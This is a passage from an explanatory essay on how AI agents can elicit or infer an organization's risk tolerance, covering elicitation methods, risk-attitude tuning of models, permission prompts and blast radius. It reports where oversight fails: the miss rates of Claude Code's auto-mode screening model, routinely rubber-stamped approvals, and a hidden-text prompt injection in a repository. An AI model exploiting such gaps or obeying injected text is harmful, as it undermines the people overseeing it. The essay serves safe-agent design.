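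More recent evidence is less encouraging. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game that simulates a race to develop AI. Participants' risk preferences, measured before the game, had almost no direct association with how often they chose the unsafe option. One game cannot overturn a large survey, but this result is a good reason not to apply a risk score from one setting to a very different one.

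Clatterbuck and colleagues propose using the 0–10 rating to sort users into five broad classes, each with a specific behaviour attached. For international flights, the most cautious class arrives at the airport six hours early and the least cautious arrives one hour early. The agent can then adjust within each area as it learns more. The UK government's five levels of risk appetite lack such behaviours, so an agent can do little with them. An organization could add them by stating, for example, that a "cautious" agent may restart test servers but not the payment service.

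### Proxy agents and off-the-shelf tools

An organization that has measured its attitude still has to decide how closely the agent should copy it. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models.

A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's risk attitude as closely as possible. The case for this is that people may care about the risks someone takes on their behalf, as well as the results. If a financial adviser bets a cautious client's retirement savings and wins, the client may still feel wronged. Copying also helps keep responsibility clear, since users are more likely to accept an agent's decisions as their own if they would have made the same ones.

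The developer of an off-the-shelf tool fixes or tightly limits the tool's risk attitude. Users may be able to choose from a small menu, as investors do with pension funds. The broker Charles Schwab, for example, showed customers how three hypothetical portfolios would have performed from 1970 to 2014. The conservative one returned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14.0%, and the aggressive one returned 10.0% with a maximum loss of 44.4%. A developer could test each version of a travel agent and publish how many flights it missed. The developer could also leave out reckless versions, because it might share the blame for them.

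Clatterbuck and colleagues favour the tool model, partly because the methods for measuring attitudes are too crude for an agent to copy its user's attitude closely. They add that doctors and financial advisers do not usually copy their clients' attitudes either. They also list options between the two models, such as an agent that follows its user's attitude within limits set by the developer. OpenAI funded the report through a research grant.

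Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models is an example of such limits. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revision to guide development from 2027.

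Limits like these can sensibly apply to every customer. But an agent can't learn from them whether this retailer would rather lose 20 minutes of orders or a folder of old reports, and no developer could know that. The tool model works best for an organization when the developer sets the outer limits and the organization sets its own tolerances within them.

### Which question to ask next

Managers will answer only a few questions, so each should be useful. Suppose the retailer could pay $500 for extra storage to avoid the risk of running out. The agent, or whoever sets it up, asks the head of operations, "Would you accept a 1 in 20 chance of a 20-minute checkout outage to save $500?"

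A yes implies that the manager puts the cost of the outage at $10,000 or less, because a 1 in 20 chance of a larger loss would have an expected cost above the $500 saving. A risk-averse manager who said yes would put the cost even lower, so $10,000 is still an upper limit. A no is harder to interpret, because the manager may think the outage would cost more than $10,000 or may simply dislike the gamble. The 1 in 20 chance is hypothetical, so the agent still needs to estimate the real one.

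#### Minimax regret

One way to choose questions is to look at how badly the agent could go wrong without the answer. The regret of an option is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have been:

maximum regret of x = max over L of [cost(x, L) − min over y of cost(y, L)]

The agent provisionally picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, asks a question that should reduce that regret, and stops asking when the regret is small enough. Suppose it knows that the chance of an outage is 1 in 20, but knows only that the outage would cost between $2,000 and $20,000. Running the risk has an expected cost of $100 to $1,000, and buying space costs $500.

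| What the agent knows about L | Maximum regret of running the risk | Maximum regret of buying space | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 to $20,000 | $500 | $400 | Buy space |
| $2,000 to $11,000 | $50 | $400 | Run the risk |
| $2,000 to $10,000 | $0 | $400 | Run the risk |

Asking whether the outage would cost more than $11,000 halves the range but could leave a regret of $50. The retailer might accept that and stop. Asking about $10,000 instead settles the choice completely, because the two options are equally good at that cost.

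Researchers developed this approach partly for allocating computing resources. *Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation* (2012), co-written by Craig Boutilier, tested it on a simulated data centre. One strategy halved the ranges of possible values, whether or not they affected the decision. Another asked only about values that affected the current best allocation or the alternative that might outperform it by the most. This quickly reduced the possible shortfall, called regret.

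*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) extends the method to tasks with many steps, in which the value of an action depends on the state of the system. In a computing test with 900 combinations of state and action, regret came close to zero after about 200 questions, which is far fewer than one per combination but far more than a busy manager would answer. Policies that minimized regret also did much better than policies that prepared for the worst case. An organization that tells its agent to assume the worst about every unanswered question may therefore get much worse results.

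#### Questions about side effects

Instructions often give a goal without listing what must stay unchanged. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, study a robot told to turn off a switch in a building with doors, boxes and a carpet. The robot may know that it is allowed to open one door and must not dirty the carpet, but have no information about the boxes. Their method starts with the best plan that changes only what the person has explicitly permitted. It then chooses which unlisted features to ask about to minimize the largest possible regret after the answer. In a shorter paper, *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018), they report that the method was faster than a more exhaustive search and chose better questions than the best earlier rule of thumb.

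For the retailer's agent, the unlisted features include the old volume and the number of copies of customer data. The agent would only ask whether it may make a second copy if archiving could turn out better than the options it already has. Later work by the same researchers, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, looks for the fewest questions needed either to find a safe plan or to prove that none exists. With such a proof, the agent can stop asking and report that it cannot do the task safely.

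#### Bayesian questions

A Bayesian method gives each possible answer a probability, updates the probabilities after every reply, and asks the question that should reduce uncertainty most. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) credits the usual measure, expected information gain, to the statistician Dennis Lindley's work of 1956. For a question q about the cost L,

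EIG(q) = H(answer to q) − average of H(answer to q, given L)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If people always answer accurately, the second term is zero, and the best yes-or-no question is the one whose two answers are closest to equally likely.

Suppose the agent considers outage costs of $2,000, $4,000, $6,000 and $14,000 equally likely. Asking whether the outage would cost more than $5,000 gains one bit of information, while asking about $10,000 gains only 0.81. If the manager gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the $5,000 question gains 0.53 bits. An agent following the rule would still ask the $5,000 question, although a yes would leave both $6,000 and $14,000 possible and the storage decision open, whereas the $10,000 question would settle it. An organization that needs a decision more than a precise estimate should therefore choose questions by the decisions they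 could change.

In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained a small language model to imitate a program that chooses questions by information gain. In one test, a simulated user had hidden preferences over eight attributes of films. The model could ask the user to compare ten pairs of films before recommending one of 40 others. On a scale from 0 (the user's favourite) to 1 (the least favourite), its recommendations improved from an average of 0.50, no better than chance, to 0.10. The program it imitated scored 0.07, and the best language model previously reported on the test scored 0.16. But the skill did not carry over to a type of task the model had not trained on, so practice with films would probably not teach it to ask about downtime. The simulated user also answered every question consistently.

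#### Language models as interviewers

All these methods need someone to write a list of possible questions. A language model can instead hold an open conversation, in which a manager might mention that the checkout must never go down on the last Friday in November. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) introduced a framework for this called GATE. Its interviews sometimes, but not always, captured people's preferences more accurately and with less effort than asking them to write a prompt or label examples. The interviewing model worked from simple prompts and had no explicit measure of its own uncertainty.

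A successor, STaR-GATE (2024), trained models to ask better clarifying questions. Li and colleagues object that such methods learn from language models or rules of thumb, so their questions aren't guaranteed to be close to the best available. Other methods, such as *BED-LLM* (2025), combine a language model with Bayesian calculations. Li and colleagues object that this approach adds computation to every turn of the conversation and leaves the model itself unchanged.

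An organization could use both approaches, with an open interview to discover which harms matter and a few numerical questions to measure how much they matter. Careless answers would undermine either approach.

### When managers disagree

The retailer's head of operations does not speak for the whole company on risk appetite. The operations manager might price the 20-minute outage at $4,000, the finance manager at $10,000 and the sales manager at $40,000.

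| Way of combining the answers | Combined cost | Worth paying to remove a 1 in 20 chance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $18,000 | $900 | One extreme answer can move it a long way |
| Median | $10,000 | $500 | Ignores how much more sales expects to lose |
| Most cautious | $40,000 | $2,000 | One person can set it alone |

Buchak argues for a version of the most cautious rule. When choosing for people whose attitudes to risk are unknown or differ, she would follow the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, a driver whose back seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them without belts, but not to fix the belts first and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues question this reasoning because people can also lose out when someone denies them a chance of a good outcome.

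The rule also fails when avoiding one harm increases the risk of another, as does following the stricter of two written limits. For example, sales may want storage freed quickly to prevent an outage, while finance wants the volume left alone to protect its reports.

Voting can fail as well. Suppose operations prefers deleting the volume to archiving it, and archiving to leaving it. Finance prefers archiving, which cuts the storage bill, then leaving, then deleting. Security prefers leaving the volume, which is well guarded where it is, then deleting it, then archiving it, which would create a second copy. Deleting beats archiving by two votes to one, archiving beats leaving, and leaving beats deleting, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of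 reasonable conditions in every case.

Adding up utilities avoids this problem because it accounts for how strongly people feel. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if the members and the group all maximize expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. His result does not determine the weights, and it requires a common scale for comparing one manager's "very bad" with another's. It also fails if the managers disagree about probabilities as well as values.

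A practical way to get a common scale is to divide up the questions. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Darius Braziunas and Craig Boutilier, 2007) relies mainly on local questions about a few attributes at a time, and uses a smaller number of global questions about complete outcomes to put the local answers on the same scale. In a company, system owners could answer the local questions about their own systems. An executive responsible for both finance and sales could answer the global ones, such as how many minutes without orders would be as bad as losing the reports. Disagreements would then be settled by someone with the authority to do so, as they often are in companies anyway.

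Managers can also discuss their answers before anyone combines them. They may find that they disagree only because they imagined different situations. For example, sales may have assumed an outage on the busiest day of the year, while operations assumed one at four in the morning. But senior people can dominate a meeting, so it helps to collect each manager's first answer separately beforehand.

Using language models in place of staff would probably hide much of the staff's disagreement about risk. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compares 764 people with 100 simulated agents, all running the same model without assigned personalities. The agents' risk preferences varied about half as much as the people's.

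### Getting a model to act on the answer

Models have risk attitudes before an organization tells them anything. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) tested 50 models with five methods, asking each question 100 times. Each model was fairly consistent, but even models from the same family could differ widely. Training models to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more cautious. A 10% rise in their ethics scores reduced their risk appetite by 2–8%, and the caution persisted when a prompt told them to take more risk. A company that adjusts its agent's caution should therefore recheck it whenever the underlying model changes.

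Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared three ways of changing a model's attitude to risk. Simple instructions had a large effect on scores in a 13-question test, where higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 22.7 with a neutral prompt, 44.6 with an aggressive one and 15.9 with a cautious one. This shows that a prompt can shift a model's risk attitude in the intended direction, but not that it can produce a specific degree of caution.

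To test for a specific degree, Wang and colleagues chose a target utility function and used it to generate choices between a risky option R and a safer option S:

P(choose R) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β[U(R) − U(S)]))

U is the expected utility of an option, and β sets how strongly the choice depends on the difference in U. They then checked how often each model made the same choice as the target. Showing the models up to 40 example choices in the prompt did not help, but further training did. Training on correct answers gave 58–97% agreement across six small models and six targets. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, gave 85–98%. The trained attitude carried over only partly to other settings. With four options instead of two, agreement fell to 71–94%, compared with 25% for guessing. Attitudes to health, ethical and social risks changed much less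 than attitudes to financial ones. An organization that trained its agent on money gambles could not assume the agent had learned to be careful with customer data.

Dhoot and colleagues tried to teach a more general attitude to risk, with the aim of making misaligned AI systems prefer safe deals with people to risky rebellion. They wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character, including the utility function with α = 0.01, and trained four models of 9 to 31 billion parameters to behave as if the description were always in their prompt. When the description was in the prompt, all four models followed it about equally well. When it was removed after training, the two Gemma models did nearly as well, but the two Qwen models improved much less.

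The tests in unfamiliar formats are the most relevant to agents, because real tasks seldom arrive as a menu of gambles with stated probabilities. On these tests, the best Qwen models trained on character descriptions chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on gambles. On Gemma, direct training did as well or better. When asked to allocate a budget freely instead of choosing from a menu, the directly trained models often staked all of it on the gamble. The larger Gemma model trained on a character description was instead too cautious in every close case. The Gemma models' new attitude also transferred only weakly to decisions about another person's money, which an organization's agent has to make. All four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards.

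Instructions about risk can also distort decisions that should not depend on risk attitude. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports tests in sealed-bid auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who knows what the item is worth to them should bid exactly that, however cautious they are. Models told to be risk-averse bid too low, and a risk-seeking instruction made Claude 3.5 Haiku bid far too high. Similarly, an agent told to be "cautious" might delay a harmless change or ask about everything.

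An organization can avoid some of these problems by leaving the comparison to ordinary software. A short program can multiply the retailer's $10,000 ceiling on the cost of an outage by the estimated chance of one and compare the result with the $500 for extra space, regardless of the model's attitude toward risk. The program still needs that estimate, and finance has yet to put a price on the reports.

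## Inferring tolerance from records, settings and past approvals

Finance has not put a price on the old reports, but the retailer's systems contain traces of many earlier decisions, such as which databases to back up, who may open which folders and when to restart servers. An agent can treat these decisions as evidence of which risks the organization accepts. This doesn't require interrupting anyone, but the agent has to make assumptions about why people made those decisions.

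### From choices to preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for working out what someone wants from what they do. These methods need a model of how people choose. A common one, called noisy rationality, makes better options more likely but allows for mistakes:

P(choose a) = e^(β × u(a)) ÷ Σ e^(β × u(b))

This extends the formula that Wang and colleagues used for two options to every option b that the person had.

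Suppose finance pays $600 a year for an extra backup of its payroll volume, and without that backup there would be a 2% chance each year of losing the data for good. If finance bought the backup after comparing its price with the average yearly loss it prevents, it must think losing the data would cost at least $30,000, since 2% of $30,000 is $600. But if the storage system turns on backups by default and nobody has looked at the bill, the payment isn't evidence of how much finance values the data.

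Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They explain a person's behaviour by combining preferences with a "planner", which turns those preferences into actions. Any preferences can fit the behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Someone who backs up payroll every night may value the data, may be indifferent and acting from habit, or may want to lose it and always do the opposite of what they want. Watching the person in more situations doesn't show which explanation is right. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't either, because some of the absurd ones are at least as simple as the sensible one. An agent therefore needs assumptions from outside the records, such as that finance teams generally want to keep their payroll data.

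Inferring risk tolerance from past actions requires assumptions about what people believed at the time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) points out that, because people have false beliefs and biases, a few observed actions often fit more than one set of preferences. For example, an engineer who deleted a volume may have wrongly thought it had a backup. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) warns that inferences can be badly wrong when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong, and proposes learning from tasks where the preferences are already known. An organization could do something similar by first testing its agent's inferences on systems whose owners have set explicit limits.

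### Old instructions in new situations

Written instructions are also evidence of what someone wanted, but their meaning depends on what the writer had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who tells a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, without having thought about lava. On a map without lava, an objective that penalized lava would have produced the same behaviour, so the missing penalty is not evidence that lava is acceptable. In simulations, a robot that took the objective literally drove through lava, while one that considered objectives with and without a lava penalty and planned cautiously went around it.

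Companies have many instructions of this kind. Suppose every volume on a system held temporary test data when an engineer wrote a rule to delete any volume that nobody had opened for 60 days. At the time, "delete unused test data" would have had the same effect. If the company later stores quarterly reports on that system, the literal rule deletes them about a month before finance next needs them. An agent that knows when the engineer wrote the rule and what data it was meant for can recognize that it may not apply to the reports, and ask before deleting them.

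### What people have left intact

People also leave evidence of their preferences without writing anything down. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) builds on the observation that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. In its main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the way. Alice has been moving around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she did not care about it, she might well have broken it by now.

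Their algorithm turns this reasoning into a calculation. For each possible set of preferences θ, it considers the pasts that could have led to the present state s₀ and adds up their probabilities:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past ending in s₀ | θ)

It then picks the preferences that make the present state most likely and combines them with the robot's instructions.

Shah and colleagues also tested robots told to change as little as possible. In a room with a toy train that moves by itself, the robot that avoided any change immediately broke the train to keep it in place. Their own robot inferred that the train's condition mattered but its position did not. In another test, the train needed a new battery to keep running. One of two batteries was gone and the train still worked, so their robot inferred that Alice wanted it to run and installed the last battery. Robots that avoided change let the train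 stop if their instructions did not mention it.

The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She would not have broken it even if she didn't care about it, so the intact vase was no evidence that she cared, and the robot walked over it. The robot avoided the vase only when it did not know where Alice had started and had to consider routes that passed nearby.

The same reasoning applies to an organization's systems. If staff have cleaned up a server six times and kept the same volume each time, somebody probably wants it. But the volume's survival is as uninformative as the distant vase's if nobody has ever cleaned the server. A backup is good evidence that someone wants the data only if someone had to set it up for that volume, rather than every new volume getting one automatically.

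Access rights are also evidence of risk tolerance. A payroll folder that only four of 200 employees can open suggests a low tolerance for exposure. A folder that everyone can open is weaker evidence of a high tolerance, because open access may be the default.

Change tickets, the records of planned changes, show when and how people take risks. If every checkout restart in two years happened between 2 and 4 a.m., daytime downtime is probably unwelcome. But inverse reward design implies that an approval is evidence mainly about the circumstances in which it was given. A ticket for a ten-minute restart in February is poor evidence that the same restart would be acceptable in the last week of November, when holiday shopping is heavy.

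Incident reviews are often the most direct evidence of risk tolerance, because they describe a harm and how people reacted to it. If managers demanded a second approver after a 12-minute outage, they evidently found 12 minutes too long. A review with no follow-up is harder to interpret, because the managers may have accepted the outage or just been busy.

All this goes well beyond what Shah and colleagues tested. They used small grid worlds with one person, known rules and hand-picked features. Many people with different aims shape a company's systems, and an agent seldom knows exactly how a server came to look as it does. The researchers also note that some preferences leave no trace of human effort. People want oxygen in the atmosphere but did not put it there. Similarly, a company may depend on its cloud provider's locked doors without having done anything to secure them.

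### A setup command that learns from past sessions

Claude Code's /auto-mode-setup command uses this kind of evidence to draft the description of trusted and sensitive systems that the screening model reads in auto mode. According to Anthropic, the command first asks how the person uses the project, then scans sources including the project's instructions, configuration files and repository addresses, and the person's existing auto mode settings and allow rules. It also collects the hosts, storage buckets and command names from commands Claude ran in the project's recent sessions. It doesn't read the person's messages. With permission, it can also scan the first word of each command in the person's shell history, and the names and remote hosts of other repositories in their home directory.

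The draft describes the environment and sometimes adds block or allow rules. The person has to accept or discard the whole draft, and can edit single entries only after saving it. Claude Code then offers to remove existing allow rules that auto mode ignores or that automatically approve destructive commands.

Claude Code offers to run the command if auto mode has blocked several actions and the person has not described their environment. Anthropic reasons that repeated blocks for the same destination usually mean the screening model lacks context. This is often plausible, for example when an agent keeps trying to upload files to the company's own storage. But several blocks could also mean the agent keeps trying something it should not do, and adding the destination to the trusted list would then remove a useful barrier.

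The command is much better suited to learning where a team works than what it tolerates. A bucket that appears in 30 recent commands is in use, but that does not show that customer data may go there. The agent also ran those commands itself, so a past mistake could become evidence that the destination is normal. Human review should catch such errors, but the reviewer is the person whose sessions supplied the evidence, and they may have no authority over the bucket.

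### Predicting what people will permit

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict individual permission decisions more directly. They recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant. For tasks such as booking a flight, participants decided whether a tool could have each piece of data, choosing from four options: always, just this time, not this time or never. A quarter of the permission questions included data the task did not need.

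The researchers then built a predictor using only the "always" and "never" answers, a set of 7,563 decisions by 181 people. They gave a language model each person's earlier decisions, along with predictions drawn from people who had answered similarly. The model predicted 85.1% of new decisions correctly. Keeping only its high-confidence predictions raised accuracy to 94.4%, but these covered just 26% of the requests.

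People had granted access in 69% of these decisions, so a program that always granted it would have been right just as often. The model scored 66.9% without any record of a person's past decisions and 77.7% with their decisions on just one to four tasks, so its advantage over such a program came from the record. The most worrying errors are grants that the person would have refused. Even with the full record, the model granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused, or roughly 350 of 2,319.

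The predictor also did poorly on people whose willingness to share data varied by subject. It was right only 49% of the time for one participant, who was willing to share data about travel, health and the home but not about money, shopping or social life. Organizations whose risk tolerance varies by area would pose the same problem.

Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, combined stated preferences with a language model's general knowledge. They collected 14,682 decisions about app permissions from 307 smartphone users, and asked the users to describe in their own words their attitude to sharing data. Adding these descriptions raised two models' agreement with individual users only from about 67% to about 70%. The effect varied widely, from a gain of 55 percentage points for one user to a loss of 33 for another. Some of the users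 with the largest losses had behaved in ways that contradicted their descriptions.

Agreement with users was also not always desirable, because they refused only 55% of the requests the researchers considered clearly unnecessary. A model that copied their decisions perfectly would have granted the other 45%.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent of the same name that scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, its blast radius and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. Actions with high scores go ahead silently, those in the middle go ahead with a note for later review, and those with low scores need approval. Each decision by the developer adjusts the scoring. For example, five approvals of changes to a minor file make Hedwig less likely to ask about that file again.

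In a small test with 11 file changes and simulated developers, Hedwig asked about all four changes that a cautious developer would want to review, plus two others. Claude Code, given written instructions to ask about such changes, asked about only two of the four. With a permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions, partly because it always keeps some oversight of riskier changes. Each condition was run only once, and Hedwig does not yet consider whether a change is reversible.

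Hedwig infers that developers want fewer interruptions if they have approved at least 90% of past actions. This rule would be hard to use. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If approval rates in Hedwig were similar, the rule would apply to most people, whether or not they had thought about their approvals.

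### What an approval is worth

All these systems learn from what people allowed, which may differ from what those people would accept if they understood the consequences. In the study by Wu, Yang and colleagues, people who wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data let the agent have it 78% of the time. The record would include their approval but not the misunderstanding behind it.

Anthropic's March 2026 evaluation of its screening model shows how this can go wrong in a deployed product. The test included 52 overeager actions that employees had refused or that someone had flagged later. The model's first stage, a quick check, missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. A second stage then reasoned more carefully about everything the first had flagged. This cut false alarms to 0.4%, but it also cleared some of the overeager actions, raising the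 overall miss rate to 17%.

The model's main problem was judging what the user had consented to. In one case it missed, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the model treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. The model could also treat an earlier approval of a similar action as permission, although Anthropic notes that "one approval isn't a pattern". Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions to fix this, but found no version that did more good than harm.

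A single approval may be weak evidence of what an organization will tolerate. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the organization would accept it deleting old log volumes. It asks to delete one, and the person approves. Assume people approve 99% of acceptable actions. How much the agent should raise its estimate then depends on how often they reject unacceptable ones.

| Share of unacceptable actions people refuse | Chance it is acceptable after one approval | Chance it is acceptable after one refusal |
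|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 3% |
| 13.6% | 73% | 15% |

The lower figure is the share of dangerous commands that paid testers caught in an August 2026 study by Anthropic. At that level of attention, an approval barely changes the estimate, but a refusal changes it a lot. More approvals do not necessarily help, because someone who clicks "yes" out of habit will keep doing so.

The meaning of an approval also depends on what other options the person had. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and a permission prompt offers very few. A person who dislikes a command may still approve it because refusing would stall the task. Reviews of whole plans seem more informative. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. At these rates, an answer about a plan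 can carry up to 0.96 bits of information (measured by entropy), about five times as much as an answer to a prompt. Part of the difference is probably because most prompts concern routine commands. Even so, an agent learning from past decisions should probably give rejected and corrected plans more weight than approved commands.

### Settings that record convenience

People often choose permission settings to avoid further clicks, so a setting may be a less deliberate decision than it looks. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow programming-language interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. The 5% and 43% may be shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule, so the share of rule writers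 with very broad rules could be anywhere from about half to nearly all.

The same motive probably explains other figures. Sixty-two percent of users had turned off permission prompts at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts turned off. It is unlikely that so many people decided any command was acceptable. Someone who allows every Python program probably got tired of approving harmless ones. Anthropic's auto mode reflects this by suspending the broadest allow rules while it is active and keeping narrow ones, such as permission to run a particular test.

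Even a careful person's settings may not represent the organization. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about their use of coding agents. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2.1%. An agent that learned from one developer's settings would therefore learn a good deal about that developer but perhaps little about which work the company considers risky.

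### Missing disasters and bad habits

Records contain few examples of the harms that matter most. Suppose an agent has deleted 200 apparently unused volumes and nobody has complained. If one deletion in 100 destroyed something worth $50,000, there would still be a 13% chance of seeing no complaints, and each deletion would cost $500 on average. To be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful deletions was below one in 1,000, the agent would need about 3,000 deletions without a problem. It would also have to wait, because people may not notice for months that a quarterly file is missing.

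Incident reviews only partly fill this gap, because they cover only disasters that happened to this organization and that somebody wrote up. A company that has never leaked customer data has no review of a leak, and an agent that learned only from reviews might conclude that managers worry more about slow web pages than about leaks. For rare and severe harms, written limits and direct questions are therefore better guides than inference.

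Records also contain habits that the organization would not endorse. In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who did not know of one.

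About a third of the respondents worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported more approval without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action. An agent that treated approvals as a measure of tolerance would therefore infer the most tolerance where failures could do the most damage. The answers were self-reported and the sample was not representative, but they are a strong reason not to treat approvals that way. The approvals may also be missing from the records, since only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

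### When to act on an inference and when to confirm it

The evidence suggests that an agent can often act on an inference that makes it more careful, but should get confirmation before acting on one that makes it less careful. An agent that wrongly infers that a storage volume matters usually wastes some space or asks an unnecessary question, while one that wrongly infers that the volume doesn't matter may destroy something the organization cannot replace.

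| Record | Reason for more caution | Conclusion that needs confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | Someone set up a second copy, so the data matters | There is no second copy, so the data is expendable |
| Access rights | Only four people can open the folder, so it is sensitive | Everyone can open the folder, so a contractor may see it |
| Change tickets | Staff never restart the checkout by day, so avoid doing so | Staff did it once, so it is acceptable |
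| Incident reviews | Managers objected to a 12-minute outage, so 12 minutes is too long | Nobody objected to eight minutes, so eight is fine |
| Past approvals | Someone refused a deletion, so ask about similar ones | Someone approved a deletion, so similar ones need no approval |

People seem to prefer that a model err toward refusing. In the study by Groschupp and colleagues, when the model refused something a user had allowed, the user sided with the model 60% of the time after reading its reasons. When the model allowed something the user had refused, the figure was only 27%. Incorrect explanations may have persuaded some users, but that applies to both kinds of disagreement.

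The researchers also show how to build the difference into a system. They let the model grant access only when it was 100% confident but refuse access when it was at least 50% confident, and the user decided the rest. The model then handled 64% of requests and never granted one that the user had refused. However, in 30% of the decisions it made, it refused something the user had allowed.

Caution can also cause harm directly, as in the example of the toy train without a battery. An agent that infers from old tickets that it should never delete anything will let the retailer's storage fill up. A cautious inference is a good reason to look for a safer way to fix the problem or to ask, but not a reason to ignore it.

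A useful confirmation question specifies the action, the systems and the limit. "May I delete log volumes on the test servers once they are 90 days old?" is much better than "May I clean up without asking?" The agent should ask the system owner, who also needs a way to withdraw the answer. Shukla and colleagues let developers inspect the preferences Hedwig has inferred and revoke its trust in one area of the code without erasing the rest.

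### The retailer's records

To estimate what the old reports are worth, the online retailer's agent searches last year's incident reviews. It finds that a disk failure destroyed one quarter's sales reports and that finance paid a contractor $3,000 to rebuild them. Assuming finance thought the work was worth the money, a quarter's reports were worth at least $3,000 at the time. The file names on "reports-old" cover four quarters, so the agent provisionally estimates that losing the volume would cost 4 × $3,000 = $12,000.

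That estimate could be too high, because older reports may be worth less than recent ones, or too low, because the contractor may have relied on source data that no longer exists. It is slightly more than the $10,000 ceiling on the cost of a 20-minute outage, so the agent should not assume that losing the reports would do less harm than the outage. Because the estimate is a reason for more caution, the agent can use it until finance supplies a better one.

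The access settings let only six people in finance open the volume, so the agent infers that an archive should be just as restricted. The data policy would require this anyway if the reports contain customer details.

The agent also finds that the operations employee approved the deletion of a volume named "logs-old" two months ago. It does not count this as permission to delete "reports-old", even though the names are similar and nobody complained, because the approval covered a different volume with different contents and the employee may have no authority over finance's data. The agent now has a provisional estimate of how bad losing the reports would be, but it still needs to estimate how likely finance is to need them and how likely full storage is to stop the shop.

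## Estimating what an action could damage

The agent has a rough price for the old reports from the retailer's records, but it does not know how likely deleting them is to cause trouble, or for whom. People use "blast radius" to mean either an agent's reach, which is everything its credentials would let it damage, or an action's effect, which is what one tool call would change. The retailer's agent may be able to delete every volume the company owns, but deleting "reports-old" affects only that volume and whatever depends on it.

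### Reach and effect

Reach is the easier of the two to measure, because existing permissions determine it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines reach as the set of operations an agent can cause on each resource, directly or through a credential or tool. In the paper's example, a coding assistant has to summarize the open issues in one GitHub repository, which requires two read-only tools on that repository. A common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can access.

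The summary changes nothing if all goes well, but the extra reach matters when something goes wrong, for example if hidden text in a public repository tricks the assistant into publishing its user's private code. Extra reach also seems common. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions.

*Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that delegate work to other agents, adds a budget to this measure. Each resource has a damage score between 0 and 1, and each agent has a ceiling that its actions use up. An agent with a ceiling of 0.5 that has already used 0.3 cannot act on a resource with a score of 0.4. When an agent starts another agent, the new one gets no more scope or budget than the first has, which limits the damage an attacker can do by taking over a helper agent.

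Reach gives a worst case without anyone having to predict what the agent will do. But it can't help an agent choose between two actions that the same credentials permit. To compare them, the agent has to look at what each action would affect.

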